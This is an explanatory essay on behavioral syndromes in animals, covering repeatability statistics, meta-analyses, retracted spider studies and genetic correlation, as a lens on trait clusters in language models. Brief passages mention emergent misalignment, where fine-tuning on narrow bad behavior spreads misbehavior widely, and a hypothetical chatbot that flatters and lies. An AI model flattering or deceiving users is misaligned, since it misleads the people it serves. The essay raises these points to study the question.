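# Behavioral syndromes in animals and what they show about trait clusters in language models

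## What a behavioral syndrome is and why language models raise the question

In behavioral ecology, the study of how behavior serves survival and reproduction, a behavioral syndrome is a correlation between two or more behaviors across the individuals in a population. For example, if the fish in a pond that take the most risks near a predator also tend to attack their neighbors most, the population has a syndrome of boldness and aggression. "Syndrome" here has its older meaning of things that occur together and doesn't imply illness.

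Human traits also tend to occur together, and those of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, appear to as well. A "trait cluster" is any such set of dispositions, in animals, humans or language models. Animals are worth comparing with language models because a language model learns from text that describes traits, while a spider's traits can cluster without the spider ever reading or hearing a description of them.

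### Personality, type and syndrome

Much of the present vocabulary comes from *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004), a short review that criticized a tendency among behavioral ecologists to treat behavior as almost infinitely flexible. If each animal does whatever is best in each situation, a researcher can study feeding, mating and defense separately and ignore the differences between individuals.

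Sih and colleagues started from consistent differences between individuals. All the animals in a population may become more or less aggressive as conditions change, while some remain more aggressive than others throughout. A generally aggressive animal does well where aggression helps, as in a contest over food, and badly where the same tendency carries over into a setting that calls for caution or care, such as looking after young. Behavior that looks senseless in one setting may therefore make sense as a carryover from another. In one of their examples, some female fishing spiders apparently attack every male that approaches, and so never mate. The biologists who described the spiders hypothesized that selection favors voracious feeding in hungry juvenile females, and that the voracity persists into adulthood, when it does harm.

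In this literature, animal personality means differences in behavior between individuals that persist over time or across situations. The term does not imply an inner life. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007) write in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution* that an animal's behavior may change with age or surroundings, as long as the differences between individuals largely remain. For example, a flock shows personality if every bird becomes more timid in winter but the boldest bird in summer is still the boldest.

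Sih and colleagues also distinguished contexts from situations. A context is a functional category of behavior, such as feeding, mating, defense against predators, or care of the young. A situation is a set of conditions at one point in time, such as a predator nearby or the breeding season. Comparing how actively an animal feeds with and without a predator nearby changes the situation but keeps the context, while comparing its feeding with its fighting changes the context. Their definition of a syndrome covers both comparisons. So does the longer companion paper, Sih, Bell and colleagues (2004), in *Behavioral Syndromes*, which also counts correlations within a single context. Later writers tend to make a sharper distinction, which is more useful for a comparison with language models. *No personality without experience?*, a study of tadpoles, reserves "personality" for consistency in one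 behavior and "syndrome" for a correlation between behaviors with different functions. Under those definitions, only behaviors that are themselves consistent can form a syndrome.

A behavioral type is an individual's characteristic level of the behaviors in question, such as bold and aggressive or shy and peaceable, whereas a syndrome is a property of a population. The two are easy to confuse, so here is an example with invented numbers. Ten fish live in two ponds, five in each. A researcher tests every fish many times for boldness and aggression and averages its scores for each on a scale from 0 to 10.

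| Fish | Pond A: boldness | Pond A: aggression | Pond B: boldness | Pond B: aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Fish 5 has the same type in both ponds, very bold and very aggressive. The ponds also have the same average boldness, average aggression and spread of scores. But only pond A has a syndrome, because the correlation between boldness and aggression is 0.98 there and exactly 0 in pond B, where the same five aggression scores belong to different fish. An observer who watched only fish 5 could not tell whether its pond had a syndrome.

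In *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, MacKay and Haskell (2015) use a similar thought experiment about a newly discovered species with two populations. Aggression toward unfamiliar members of the species is correlated with aggression toward predators in only one of the populations. MacKay and Haskell add an ecological reason for the difference. Defending food against neighbors matters more where food lies in clumps and the animals live crowded together than where food is spread evenly and neighbors are few.

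The averaging in the example matters because an animal's behavior also changes from moment to moment. A hungry fish may be both bolder and more aggressive than usual, and less so once it has eaten. This is a within-individual correlation, which relates an individual's momentary departures from its own averages. A syndrome is an among-individual correlation, which relates different individuals' long-run average behaviors. In *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, Laskowski, Chang and colleagues (2022) prefer the more exact term "among-individual correlation" to "syndrome", and they note that the two correlations are independent and can even have opposite signs. Researchers need to test the same animals repeatedly to distinguish them. These tests also measure a behavior's repeatability, the share of its variation that is due to lasting differences between individuals.

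A syndrome can span feeding, fighting, mating and parental care, or it can stay within one of these. Sih and colleagues distinguish the stability of an individual's type over its lifetime from the stability of a population's correlation as its members grow up. In pond A, fish 1 and fish 5 could change places, the timid one turning bold and aggressive and the other doing the reverse, and the pond would still have the same syndrome.

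### Boldness, aggression and exploration

Three traits recur in this research. Boldness is an animal's willingness to take risks, aggression is its readiness to attack others of its species, and exploration is how active it is in unfamiliar places or how readily it approaches unfamiliar objects.

The borders between them are partly a matter of convention. Réale and colleagues proposed five categories, these three plus activity and sociability. They limited boldness to situations that are risky but not new, so a fish's response to a pike is classed separately from its response to a strange plastic toy. *When aggressiveness could be too risky*, a study of superb fairy-wrens, summarizes the scheme as classing reactions to a new environment, food or object under exploration. Other researchers use "bold" more loosely.

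Researchers record specific behaviors, such as how many seconds an animal waits before leaving a shelter, how far it travels in an open tank, and how often it starts a fight. MacKay and Haskell remark that aggression has no unit. Laskowski and colleagues go further, objecting that biologists have turned the five categories, which Réale and colleagues offered as a working tool, into the standard model of how behavior varies in all animals. Researchers are usually guessing when they decide whether the wait in the shelter and the distance in the tank express one trait or two. Laskowski and colleagues would rather researchers name what they measured and leave the interpretation for later.

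This caution matters for a comparison with language models because the words "bold" and "aggressive" have human associations. A person who hears that an animal is bold may half expect it to be aggressive. But the correlation in pond A is between counts of what the fish did, so it would hold whatever the researcher called the two measures.

### Language models and their personas

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It writes by choosing a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The calculation uses adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that store what the model has learned.

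Developers set the numbers by training. In pretraining, the first stage, they run the model on a large body of text, mostly by human authors, and after each guess they adjust the numbers slightly to make the word that came next more likely. The model can learn what courage is without being taught it directly, because a story whose hero has just charged at a wolf tends to continue differently from one whose hero hid in the barn, and a model that captures the difference predicts better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers can use it to turn a model that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions politely.

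A pretrained model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, so it can continue a text in the voice of a nurse, a pirate or a swindler. A persona is a character, with its typical traits, that a language model can represent and act out. The courteous assistant that most users meet is arguably another persona, which fine-tuning has made the default. Traits in models can also change together in unwelcome ways. For example, fine-tuning a model on examples of bad behavior in one narrow area sometimes makes it behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

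A syndrome is a property of a population, and for language models it is not obvious what the population is. It could be models from different companies, copies of one model after different fine-tuning, or the personas within a single model. Whether we find a syndrome could depend on which of these we choose, as it does with pond A and pond B. A single chatbot that both flatters and lies has a behavioral type, like fish 5, but is not evidence of a syndrome.

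### Why animals help

Whether language models share human trait clusters may depend on where those clusters come from. A model may learn them from text if they come from language or culture, but it may lack them if they come from genes and bodies, which it doesn't have.

These alternatives overlap, because people can describe a cluster that their descriptions did not create. Suppose that hormones alone made bold people aggressive. Novelists, biographers and court reporters would still write about bold, aggressive people, and a model trained on their writing could pick up the pairing. We therefore need to ask what produces a cluster in living creatures and, separately, whether people write about it often and accurately enough for a model to learn it. On this reasoning, models are most likely to lack clusters that arise in the body and that people rarely notice or describe.

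In humans, the possible causes of correlated traits are hard to separate. If bold boys fight more, the reason may be their genes or hormones, how their parents treat them, or that they have learned from how people talk that boldness and fighting are supposed to go together. Researchers can't ethically raise children without language to test whether this learning is the cause.

Animals do not have human language, so if boldness and aggression go together in a fish or a spider, language is not necessary for that cluster. Something in genes, hormones, selection or experience is enough to produce it. This does not prove that the same cluster has the same cause in humans, since culture may also contribute to it. A cluster's absence in animals also does not show that language is needed to produce it, because the animals may lack one of the traits. For example, spiders cannot make promises, so studying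 them cannot show whether people who keep promises tend to be generous.

Trait clusters in animals may still owe something to social influence, because some animals learn from one another. Laskowski and colleagues cite studies in which individual fish and birds adjusted their behavior to that of their group-mates, and Sih and colleagues mention that the social transmission of new feeding habits may help birds move into new habitats. Species that live mostly alone, or animals reared in isolation, therefore give a cleaner comparison than flocks or shoals.

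### Possible causes

Six kinds of cause could make traits cluster.

- One gene may affect several traits (pleiotropy), or gene variants at different sites may occur together more often than chance would give (linkage disequilibrium), and either can produce a genetic correlation, a correlation between the inherited components of two traits.
- A hormone, a stress response or the rate at which a body uses energy may influence several behaviors at once; a consistent pattern of behavioral and hormonal response to stress is a coping style, which biologists often describe as proactive (bold, aggressive, quick to form routines) or reactive (cautious and attentive to change).
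- Predators, rivals or food supply may favor certain combinations of traits over others, so that bold fighters and shy pacifists both prosper while shy fighters do not, which biologists call correlational selection.
- Individual experience, or plain chance, may set an animal on a course that shapes several of its behaviors, as when a young fish happens to settle where food is plentiful and grows faster than its siblings.
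- Animals and people may pick up behaviors from one another in sets, by social transmission, which means learning from others with or without language.
- People may group traits together in words, stories and stereotypes, whether or not the traits go together in anyone's conduct.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same cluster. Selection acts on inherited variation, so it may explain why a combination of traits lasts, while a shared gene explains how an individual animal develops it. Hormones depend on both genes and environment. People may also start by accurately describing a cluster that has any of the other causes, and then exaggerate it.

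The cause of a trait cluster also affects how easily one trait can be changed without the others. Sih and colleagues expect a correlation between behaviors to be harder to break when the behaviors share a mechanism than when their mechanisms are independent. If one hormone drives both boldness and aggression, a breeder who selects the most peaceful fish will probably end up with timid ones. If the two traits depend on separate genes that happen to occur together, the breeder has a better chance of getting fish that are peaceful and bold. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they try to change one trait by fine-tuning and leave the rest as they were.

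## How syndromes are measured and how strong they are

Whether someone can change one trait without affecting the others depends partly on how strongly the traits are linked. Biologists estimate this by giving the same animals several behavioral tests and correlating the scores. A correlation between test scores does not by itself establish a syndrome, however, and many published correlations may combine a real syndrome with other sources of correlation.

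### The usual tests

To test exploration, researchers usually put an animal in a place it has never seen and record how it moves. Singh and Bhat (2026), in *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, marked 56 squares on the floor of a tank and counted how many different squares each fish entered in each of two minutes. Schabacker, Castiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats*, released wild nectar-feeding bats one at a time into a family-sized camping tent for half an hour. Their measurements included how long each bat flew and how many of 17 sectors of the walls and ceiling it visited.

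Researchers can also put a strange object in a familiar place. Garamszegi, Markó and colleagues did this in *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* (2015), using male collared flycatchers, small migratory songbirds, at nest-boxes near Budapest. A courting male lands on the entrance hole of his box to attract a female. The researchers set a caged female on the box and timed how long the male took to land. Then they fixed a sheet of white paper with small colored drawings to the front of the box and timed him again. They measured his novelty avoidance as the second time minus the first. The second time alone would make a male who was merely slow to court look timid.

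Boldness tests expose an animal to a real or apparent danger. In the flycatcher test, a person walked toward the male until he flew off and did not come back. Males that let the person come closer were scored as bolder. The zebrafish began in a chamber with artificial plants and had five minutes to leave through a small window, and fish that left sooner counted as bolder. Schabacker and colleagues shone a bright torch on a feeder and recorded how soon and how often each bat fed in the light.

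To measure aggression, researchers give the animal an opponent. Garamszegi and colleagues put a caged rival near a male's box and timed how long the male took to attack the cage. A mirror can replace the second animal, since many fish attack their own reflections. Singh and Bhat counted how often each zebrafish hit the glass with its snout.

All of these scores can be distorted in ways that affect the correlations between them. In 45.6 percent of Singh and Bhat's boldness trials, the fish was still in the first chamber when the five minutes ended, so almost half the scores were the same 300 seconds, though some of those fish were presumably shyer than others. It also matters which animals end up in the sample. Garamszegi and colleagues failed to catch and identify 95 of 337 flycatchers after testing them, and the males that escaped tended to be shyer in all three tests. If the researchers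 had kept only the birds they caught, they would have lost much of the shy end of the range.

It can be unclear which trait a test measures. Schabacker and colleagues ran control tests, which they say few researchers in this field do. They gave the bats a familiar object as well as a strange one, and a dark feeder as well as a lit one. The bats inspected the strange object more often and fed less in the light, so as a group they evidently noticed the novelty and treated the light as a risk. But an individual bat with a high exploration score may just have been more active, not especially interested in new things. In primate studies, people who know the animals often rate their characters instead, which brings human words for traits into the measurement.

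### Repeatability

Once researchers have tested each animal at least twice, they can calculate a behavior's repeatability as a ratio of variances:

R = V_among / (V_among + V_within)

V_among is the variance of the animals' long-run averages, and V_within is the variance of each animal's scores around its own average. If V_among is 4 and V_within is 6, R is 0.4, so 40 percent of the variation in the scores comes from lasting differences between individuals. R ranges from 0, when the animals differ only from moment to moment, to 1, when each animal always gets the same score.

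Measured values for behavior tend to be moderate. Wuerz and Krüger (2015), in *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, cite two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) with averages of 0.4 and 0.48. They also point out that the underlying data are limited. In one meta-analysis, the most common number of measurements per animal was two, and only 9 percent of the studies lasted longer than a year.

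Wuerz and Krüger therefore tested captive zebra finches six times, twice at each of three life stages, from about 56 days old, shortly after independence, to about 381 days old. They measured five traits, each with its own test. Fearlessness, measured through tonic immobility, a reflex in which a bird seized by a predator goes rigid, was the most stable. Its repeatability was 0.52 over all six rounds and 0.50 between the first round and the last. Exploration of a new environment was fairly repeatable within each stage (0.37 to 0.48), but its repeatability between the first and last rounds was only 0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero. Over all rounds, repeatability was 0.23 for aggression toward a mirror and 0.17 for general activity. Boldness toward a strange object had a repeatability of only 0.03, so individual birds showed almost no consistency in it. This may be partly because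 the researchers had to use a different object each time, and some objects may have alarmed the birds more than others.

So whether a difference counts as lasting depends on the interval between tests. Schabacker and colleagues usually repeated their bat tests after about eight days, and 35 of the 39 measures were repeatable, with values between 0.31 and 0.98. In the flycatchers, the repeatability of the distance at which a male fled was 0.65 within the 2009 breeding season but 0.12 within the 2011 season. For the 21 or so males that Garamszegi and colleagues tested in more than one year, repeatability was 0.12 for this distance and 0.06 for aggression. These samples are small and the estimates are rough, but they suggest that a male who is braver than his neighbors in April may not be braver than them the next April.

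### Splitting an observed correlation

Repeatability is also what connects a raw correlation to a syndrome. Suppose that a researcher tests a hundred fish once for boldness and once for aggression, on the same afternoon, and correlates the two scores. Each score is the sum of two parts, the fish's own long-run average and its departure from that average on the day. The covariance between the scores (the extent to which they rise and fall together) is then also a sum of two parts. One comes from the averages and the other from the departures. Dividing by the standard deviations, to turn covariances into correlations, gives

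r_observed = r_among × √(R1 × R2) + r_within × √((1 − R1) × (1 − R2))

R1 and R2 are the repeatabilities of the two behaviors, r_among is the among-individual correlation, and r_within is the within-individual correlation. Only r_among measures a syndrome. The formula weights it by the geometric mean of the two repeatabilities, so when the behaviors are less repeatable, the raw correlation depends less on the syndrome and more on temporary states.

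When R1 = R2 = 0.4, a typical value, the first weight is √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4 and the second is √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. The table gives the raw correlation for three invented populations, calculated first from a single test of each behavior and then from averages over ten tests of each.

| Population | r_among | r_within | Correlation from one test | Correlation from ten-test averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
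| Real syndrome, no shared passing states | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| No syndrome, shared passing states | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Real syndrome, opposed passing states | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

A researcher who tested each animal once would find the strongest correlation in the population that has no syndrome. In that population, each fish's boldness and aggression rise and fall together from day to day, but fish that are bolder on average are not more aggressive on average. The researcher would find no correlation in the third population, although its syndrome is as strong as the first population's.

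Averaging ten tests of each animal tells the populations apart because day-to-day variation partly cancels out. The repeatability of an average of n tests is nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), which is 0.87 for R = 0.4 and n = 10. Researchers with enough data prefer to estimate r_among and r_within separately, in a single statistical model fitted to all the repeated scores. Such models need many animals and several tests of each, and few field studies have both.

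The formula applies to any population whose members vary from moment to moment, including language models. A model's answers change with the wording of the question and with the random choice among likely next words. If a researcher gives each of twenty models one questionnaire in one conversation and then correlates their flattery with their dishonesty, some quirk of the questionnaire may have raised or lowered both scores together in some of the models. This raw correlation is ambiguous in the same way as the one from the fish tested on one afternoon.

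### The average correlation

The best-known estimate of how strong syndromes are in general comes from a 2012 paper by Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes*. They collected correlations between activity, aggression, exploration and risk-taking in more than 50 vertebrate species. They combined the results within each study so that no group of animals counted twice, which gave 105 independent estimates. The mean correlation was 0.264 (95 percent confidence interval 0.210 to 0.316).

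That figure is probably too high, because the literature contained fewer small studies with null or negative results than it would if researchers published everything they found. When Garamszegi and colleagues used a standard method to fill in the 15 missing studies, the mean fell to 0.198 (0.138 to 0.257). By convention in ecology, a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. A correlation of 0.2 means that differences in one behavior account for about 4 percent of the variation in the other.

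A researcher needs about 198 animals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size. The average sample was 45, and only one publication had a sample larger than 198, so it isn't surprising that just 40 of the 105 estimates were statistically significant. Garamszegi and colleagues estimate that between 19 and 25 percent of the studies may have wrongly concluded that there was no correlation. Small studies miss weak syndromes, and those that do report a correlation are more likely to be published, so the literature errs in both directions.

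These are raw correlations, and most of the original studies did not separate the among-individual part from the within-individual part. We can use the formula to see how much that matters, taking repeatability as about 0.48, the average in the data that allowed an estimate. If passing states contributed nothing, a raw correlation of 0.198 would imply an among-individual correlation of about 0.42, which is a fairly strong syndrome. If the among-individual and within-individual correlations were equal, both would be about 0.20. If there were no syndromes at all, a within-individual correlation of 0.38 would produce the same raw correlation.

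Garamszegi and colleagues have some evidence against the last possibility. Raw correlations were stronger where the behaviors were more repeatable, as the formula predicts if the correlations come mainly from lasting differences between animals. If they came mainly from passing states, more repeatable behaviors should have had weaker correlations. Garamszegi and colleagues are rightly cautious about this, because the pattern comes from only 41 estimates and the studies differ in many other ways.

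In the raw data, 195 of the 250 correlations were positive. This is more interesting than their average size, because natural selection could as easily favor bold, peaceful animals as bold, aggressive ones. One explanation Garamszegi and colleagues consider is a general temperament, a lasting characteristic that makes an animal shy or bold across many settings. But they warn against reading too much into this, because the sample contains only the behaviors that personality researchers like to study.

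The correlations also vary widely around the average. Among great tits, a European songbird, 11 estimates from five populations ranged from −0.223 to 0.572, and estimates for stickleback populations varied about as widely. Correlations were stronger in fish and reptiles than in birds and mammals. They were also stronger when researchers tested both behaviors in the same room or tank than when they used different places, which suggests that the testing place accounts for some of the correlation. Neither living in the wild or captivity nor the time between tests made a detectable difference. Closely related species were not noticeably more alike in the strength of their correlations.

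A follow-up by Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg (2013), *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviors with implications for behavioral syndromes*, looked at each pair of traits separately, using 81 papers. It again found generally weak correlations, but they differed widely between pairs. Exploration of a new environment had a correlation of 0.345 with activity, while exploration of a new object had a correlation of only 0.074, even though both tests are said to measure exploration. This is probably because researchers often score exploration of a new environment by how far the animal moves, which is close to what they mean by activity. Laskowski and colleagues' advice to name the measurement first and infer the trait later therefore seems sensible.

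In the 2013 analysis, the correlation between aggression and exploration of a new environment weakened once the researchers controlled for the other traits, so part of it may exist only because both correlate with a third trait, such as activity. The correlation between exploring new objects and taking risks remained after the same adjustment. Average repeatability was much the same for every behavior, so differences in repeatability do not explain why some pairs of behaviors were more strongly correlated than others.

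It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond vertebrates, which make up about 5 percent of animal species. The preprint *Ungeneralizable generalizations?* (Dochtermann, Sekhar and Nakagawa) reanalyzed 15 meta-analyses of animal behavior that covered both vertebrates and invertebrates, and found that 65 percent of the estimates came from vertebrates. Reweighting the estimates to match the actual proportions of species changed the averages by about 35 percent, and in 10 of 43 cases a significant result became non-significant or the reverse. The 2012 average for trait correlations can't be corrected this way because it includes no invertebrates.

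If these averages are roughly right, biology alone usually produces rather loose clusters. Even at an among-individual correlation of 0.42, more than 80 percent of the variation in animals' average aggression would be unrelated to their average boldness, and a population would contain plenty of bold, peaceful animals. If the traits of language models turn out to be much more tightly correlated than this, the looser clusters in animals would not be enough to explain why.

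### Correlations that change with the year and the animal's age

An average across species is weak evidence of whether a given population's syndrome lasts. Garamszegi and colleagues could check this in the flycatchers because they ran the same tests in eight breeding seasons between 2007 and 2015, excluding 2008, when they tested too few birds. They scored all three behaviors so that a positive correlation between any two means that males who are bolder in one test also tend to be bolder in the other.

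Aggression and risk-taking had a correlation of 0.320 over the whole period, with an interval from 0.211 to 0.420, and it did not differ detectably from year to year. Novelty avoidance and risk-taking had a weaker but also steady correlation of 0.155. The correlation between novelty avoidance and aggression was 0.182, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.361, which includes zero. This average is of limited use because the correlation was positive in some years and negative in others, such as 2011.

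Garamszegi and colleagues compared these yearly swings with temperature, the rate of nest predation, competition for nest-boxes and the proportion of young males. The correlation was higher in years with more young males, and also in years with more competition once they took the other factors into account. They describe the analysis as hypothesis generation, and eight years of data are too few to test four possible causes with much confidence.

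The steady correlation between aggression and risk-taking looks like a real syndrome, and the researchers consider it the best candidate of the three. In five of the seasons they retested about half the males, two to six times each, and this pair had the strongest among-individual correlation. But aggression was barely repeatable in most seasons, which limits how much of the raw correlation a syndrome could explain. The square root of the product of the two traits' repeatabilities is the largest raw correlation that even a perfect syndrome could produce without a contribution from temporary states. It is 0.47 for 2009 but between 0.07 and 0.31 for the other four seasons, below the overall correlation of 0.32. Taken at face value, these figures mean that some of the correlation came from the males' state at the time. The researchers measured how close a person could come while the male was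 still busy with his caged rival, so a male in an aggressive mood that morning could easily have scored high on both traits. They did require him to notice the person and return at least once, which should exclude males too absorbed to see anyone coming. However, the repeatabilities come from only 16 to 28 males a season and could be quite inaccurate.

Wuerz and Krüger found no significant correlations among the five traits in zebra finches that were newly independent or a year old. At about three to four months, however, activity correlated with aggression (0.49) and with boldness (−0.56), and boldness correlated with aggression (−0.57). The more aggressive birds were therefore more timid toward a strange object, the opposite of the field's standard example, in which more aggressive animals are bolder. These correlations came almost entirely from the females, whose correlation between boldness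 and aggression was −0.69. The males had no such correlations at that age.

Wuerz and Krüger call this pattern a syndrome, but at that age the repeatability of boldness was 0.16 and that of aggression 0.29, and neither was clearly above zero. With repeatabilities that low, even a perfect among-individual correlation would by itself produce a raw correlation of only about 0.22 from single tests or 0.35 from averages of two. They found 0.57. Unless the repeatabilities are badly underestimated, much of the pattern must have come from the birds' temporary states. It would not count as a syndrome under the stricter definition in the tadpole study, which allows only consistent behaviors to form one.

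### Recent studies that separate the two levels

More researchers now estimate the among-individual and within-individual correlations separately, and they often find weaker links than the raw correlation suggested. *Effect of Warming on Personality of Mosquitofish (Gambusia affinis) and Medaka Fish* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example. Mosquitofish are an American species that people have spread around the world to eat mosquito larvae, and medaka are small fish native to East Asia. The researchers kept 80 fish of each species in separate containers, half at a constant 20 °C and half in water warmed in steps to 25 °C and then 30 °C. They tested every fish three times for sociability, boldness, exploration and response to a new object.

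All four behaviors were moderately repeatable, at around 0.3, and several had positive raw correlations. But the among-individual correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.36 in mosquitofish and from −0.02 to 0.02 in medaka when the researchers scored behavior by distance traveled, and every interval included zero. The raw correlations came from covariation within individuals. When a fish was more sociable than its own average, it was usually also more exploratory than its own average, but fish that were more sociable over the long run were not reliably more exploratory than other fish.

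Wang and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that both species have behavioral syndromes, even though they describe the among-individual correlations as negligible in the results. They found no syndrome in either species by the definition used here. This is less certain for mosquitofish than for medaka, because an estimate of 0.36 is consistent with a moderate syndrome that 80 fish were too few to confirm.

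The test design makes strong within-individual correlations likely. The researchers dropped the new object into the tank at the end of the exploration test and scored both tests by how far the fish swam. A fish that was lively that day would have scored high on both. Warmth also made the fish swim more in several of the tests, so temperature alone could move several scores together.

Singh and Bhat studied zebrafish from slow-flowing waters in West Bengal, which rain and runoff can turn cloudy. For a month, they kept some fish in clear water and others in water clouded with fine clay, and 42 from each group survived to be tested. They tested each fish for activity, aggression and boldness in both clear and cloudy water, then repeated the tests after a two-day gap.

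Only one among-individual correlation was distinguishable from zero. Among fish that had lived in clear water, activity and the boldness score had a correlation of −0.379 (interval −0.719 to −0.067). The score is the time a fish took to emerge, so the negative correlation means that more active fish were bolder. Aggression was not part of any syndrome. The researchers estimated about a dozen such correlations, so one could have appeared distinguishable from zero by chance.

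The fish from cloudy water had no detectable syndrome, but they had a within-individual correlation of 0.264 between aggression and the boldness score. The score counts seconds of delay, so it seems that a fish attacked the mirror more on the occasions when it was slower to emerge. Fish from cloudy water were also less consistent in boldness when the researchers moved them between clear and cloudy water, with a repeatability of 0.357 compared with 0.754 for the other fish. Singh and Bhat suggest that living in murky water makes fish more flexible and that stable syndromes form more readily where fish can see well. The idea is plausible, but they compared the two groups' repeatabilities without a statistical test. They also tested each fish only twice in each kind of water, and they acknowledge that more trials might change the pattern.

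The bats are the strongest recent case for a syndrome. Schabacker and colleagues tested 60 wild males in Costa Rica and looked for correlations in the 43 that were active in all the experiments. They reduced the measurements from each test to a main score, which they called proactiveness for the new environment, exploration for the new object and boldness for the lit feeder. Exploration correlated with boldness at 0.67 and with proactiveness at 0.47. The correlation between proactiveness and boldness was 0.24, which was not significant, but with only 43 bats the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.5.

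Schabacker and colleagues did not have enough data to estimate the between- and within-individual correlations in one model, so they averaged each bat's two trials and correlated the averages. They argue that this removes the within-individual correlation, but averaging two trials only reduces it. At a repeatability of 0.9, temporary states still have a weight of about 5 percent in the result, and at 0.31, the lowest value among the repeatable measures, they have about half. However, the bats took the different tests on different nights, so a bat's mood on one night could not raise two of its scores together, as may have happened with the fish.

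A more serious doubt is whether exploration and boldness were separate traits. All three scores depended heavily on how much of the cage a bat visited, how often it perched and how much of the time it flew. The exploration score gave much less weight to inspecting the strange object than to flying around. A bat that was always restless would therefore look both exploratory and bold. The weak link between proactiveness and boldness is some evidence against this explanation, because both scores depended largely on movement, so restlessness alone should have linked them too.

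### The retracted spider papers

Some of the most prominent research on personality in invertebrates came from Jonathan Pruitt, a behavioral ecologist who studied spiders that live in groups. According to a summary by the Canadian outlet True North, Pruitt claimed that bold and aggressive spiders were more likely to be hunters and group leaders. If so, a trait cluster would have helped organize a society of animals without language.

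By 2020 some of Pruitt's co-authors doubted the data. One was Kate Laskowski, who led the review that objects to treating five trait categories as a standard model. She retracted papers of her own because she could no longer trust their data, The Walrus reports. Other scientists then began to check nearly 150 of Pruitt's papers, according to Schleunes in *Top Spider Biologist’s Research Under Fire*.

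McMaster University in Ontario, where Pruitt held a research chair, found that he had "engaged in fabrication and falsification", according to Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023). The findings included duplicated data. The university decided the case on a balance of probabilities, meaning it judged the misconduct more likely than not. McMaster's summary of the findings, *Research Integrity*, lists a 2013 study of how individual personalities shape the division of tasks in a social spider. Times Higher Education's *'This might tank my career'* counts 15 retractions, 11 expressions of concern and four corrections. Pruitt's doctoral thesis was withdrawn in 2021, and he resigned in July 2022.

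These retractions do not affect the average of 0.198 from the 2012 meta-analysis, which contains only vertebrates. They remove evidence from an area that already had little, and they weaken the claim that boldness and aggression together determine a spider's role in its group. The claim may still be true, but other researchers need to test it with new spiders. The papers under an expression of concern, a journal's warning that the data may be unreliable, are more awkward because they remain in the literature, and a reader who finds one through another paper's references may never see the warning.

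## Shared genes

If the bolder animals in a population are also more aggressive, part of the reason may be that they inherit the two traits together. This can happen through pleiotropy, where the same gene affects both traits, or through linkage disequilibrium, where variants of different genes occur together more often than expected by chance. Both mechanisms can produce the same correlation, but one caused by linkage disequilibrium usually fades within a few generations unless selection maintains it.

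### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

In pleiotropy, a single gene variant makes a fish both bolder and more aggressive. In linkage disequilibrium, separate genes affect boldness and aggression, but the variants that increase each trait tend to occur in the same fish. Selection can cause linkage disequilibrium. If shy, aggressive fish and bold, unaggressive fish die young for many generations, the survivors will mostly carry matching variants.

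Sexual reproduction breaks up such matches. An animal has two copies of most genes and puts only one copy of each into an egg or sperm. It passes on copies of genes on different chromosomes independently of each other. Paired chromosomes also exchange segments (recombination), so genes on the same chromosome can separate too, more often when they are farther apart.

With random mating and no further selection, the association between genes on different chromosomes halves in each generation. A genetic correlation of 0.40 that came entirely from linkage disequilibrium between such genes would fall to about 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05. The association decays more slowly between genes close together on the same chromosome. If recombination separates two genes in only 1 percent of eggs and sperm, their association takes about 69 generations to halve.

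Reshuffling genes can't separate the effects of a single gene. Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, point out that breaking a pleiotropic link requires a molecular change, such as duplication of the gene. They suggest a breeding test to distinguish pleiotropy from linkage disequilibrium. Where boldness and aggression have a positive genetic correlation, a researcher would breed only the animals that are very aggressive but very shy. If linkage disequilibrium is the main cause of the correlation, the offspring should become aggressive and shy. If one gene controls both traits, the offspring should change little in that direction.

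### Predicting the response to selection

Biologists predict how a population will respond to selection on several traits with an equation that goes back to the geneticist Russell Lande's work in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

- Δz is the list of changes in each trait's average from one generation to the next.
- G is a table, or matrix, of inherited variation. Its diagonal holds each trait's additive genetic variance, the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on to their offspring. The other entries hold the covariances, which measure how far the inherited parts of two traits rise and fall together.
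- β is the selection gradient. For each trait, it gives how steeply reproductive success rises with that trait when the other traits stay the same.

Take boldness and aggression, both measured in standard deviations. Let each have a genetic variance of 0.3 and let the genetic correlation between them be 0.5, so that G = 0.3 × [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The covariance is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Suppose that selection favors bold, peaceful animals, with β = (0.2, −0.2). The changes are

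boldness: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.15 × (−0.2) = 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03

aggression: 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.30 × (−0.2) = 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03

Each trait moves 0.03 in its favored direction, half the 0.06 it would have moved without the genetic correlation. The table also includes two other patterns of selection.

| Selection favors | β | Change in boldness, aggression | The same without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
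| Bolder, more peaceful animals | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.03, −0.03 | 0.06, −0.06 |
| Bolder animals, whatever their aggression | (0.2, 0) | 0.06, 0.03 | 0.06, 0 |
| Bolder, more aggressive animals | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.06 |

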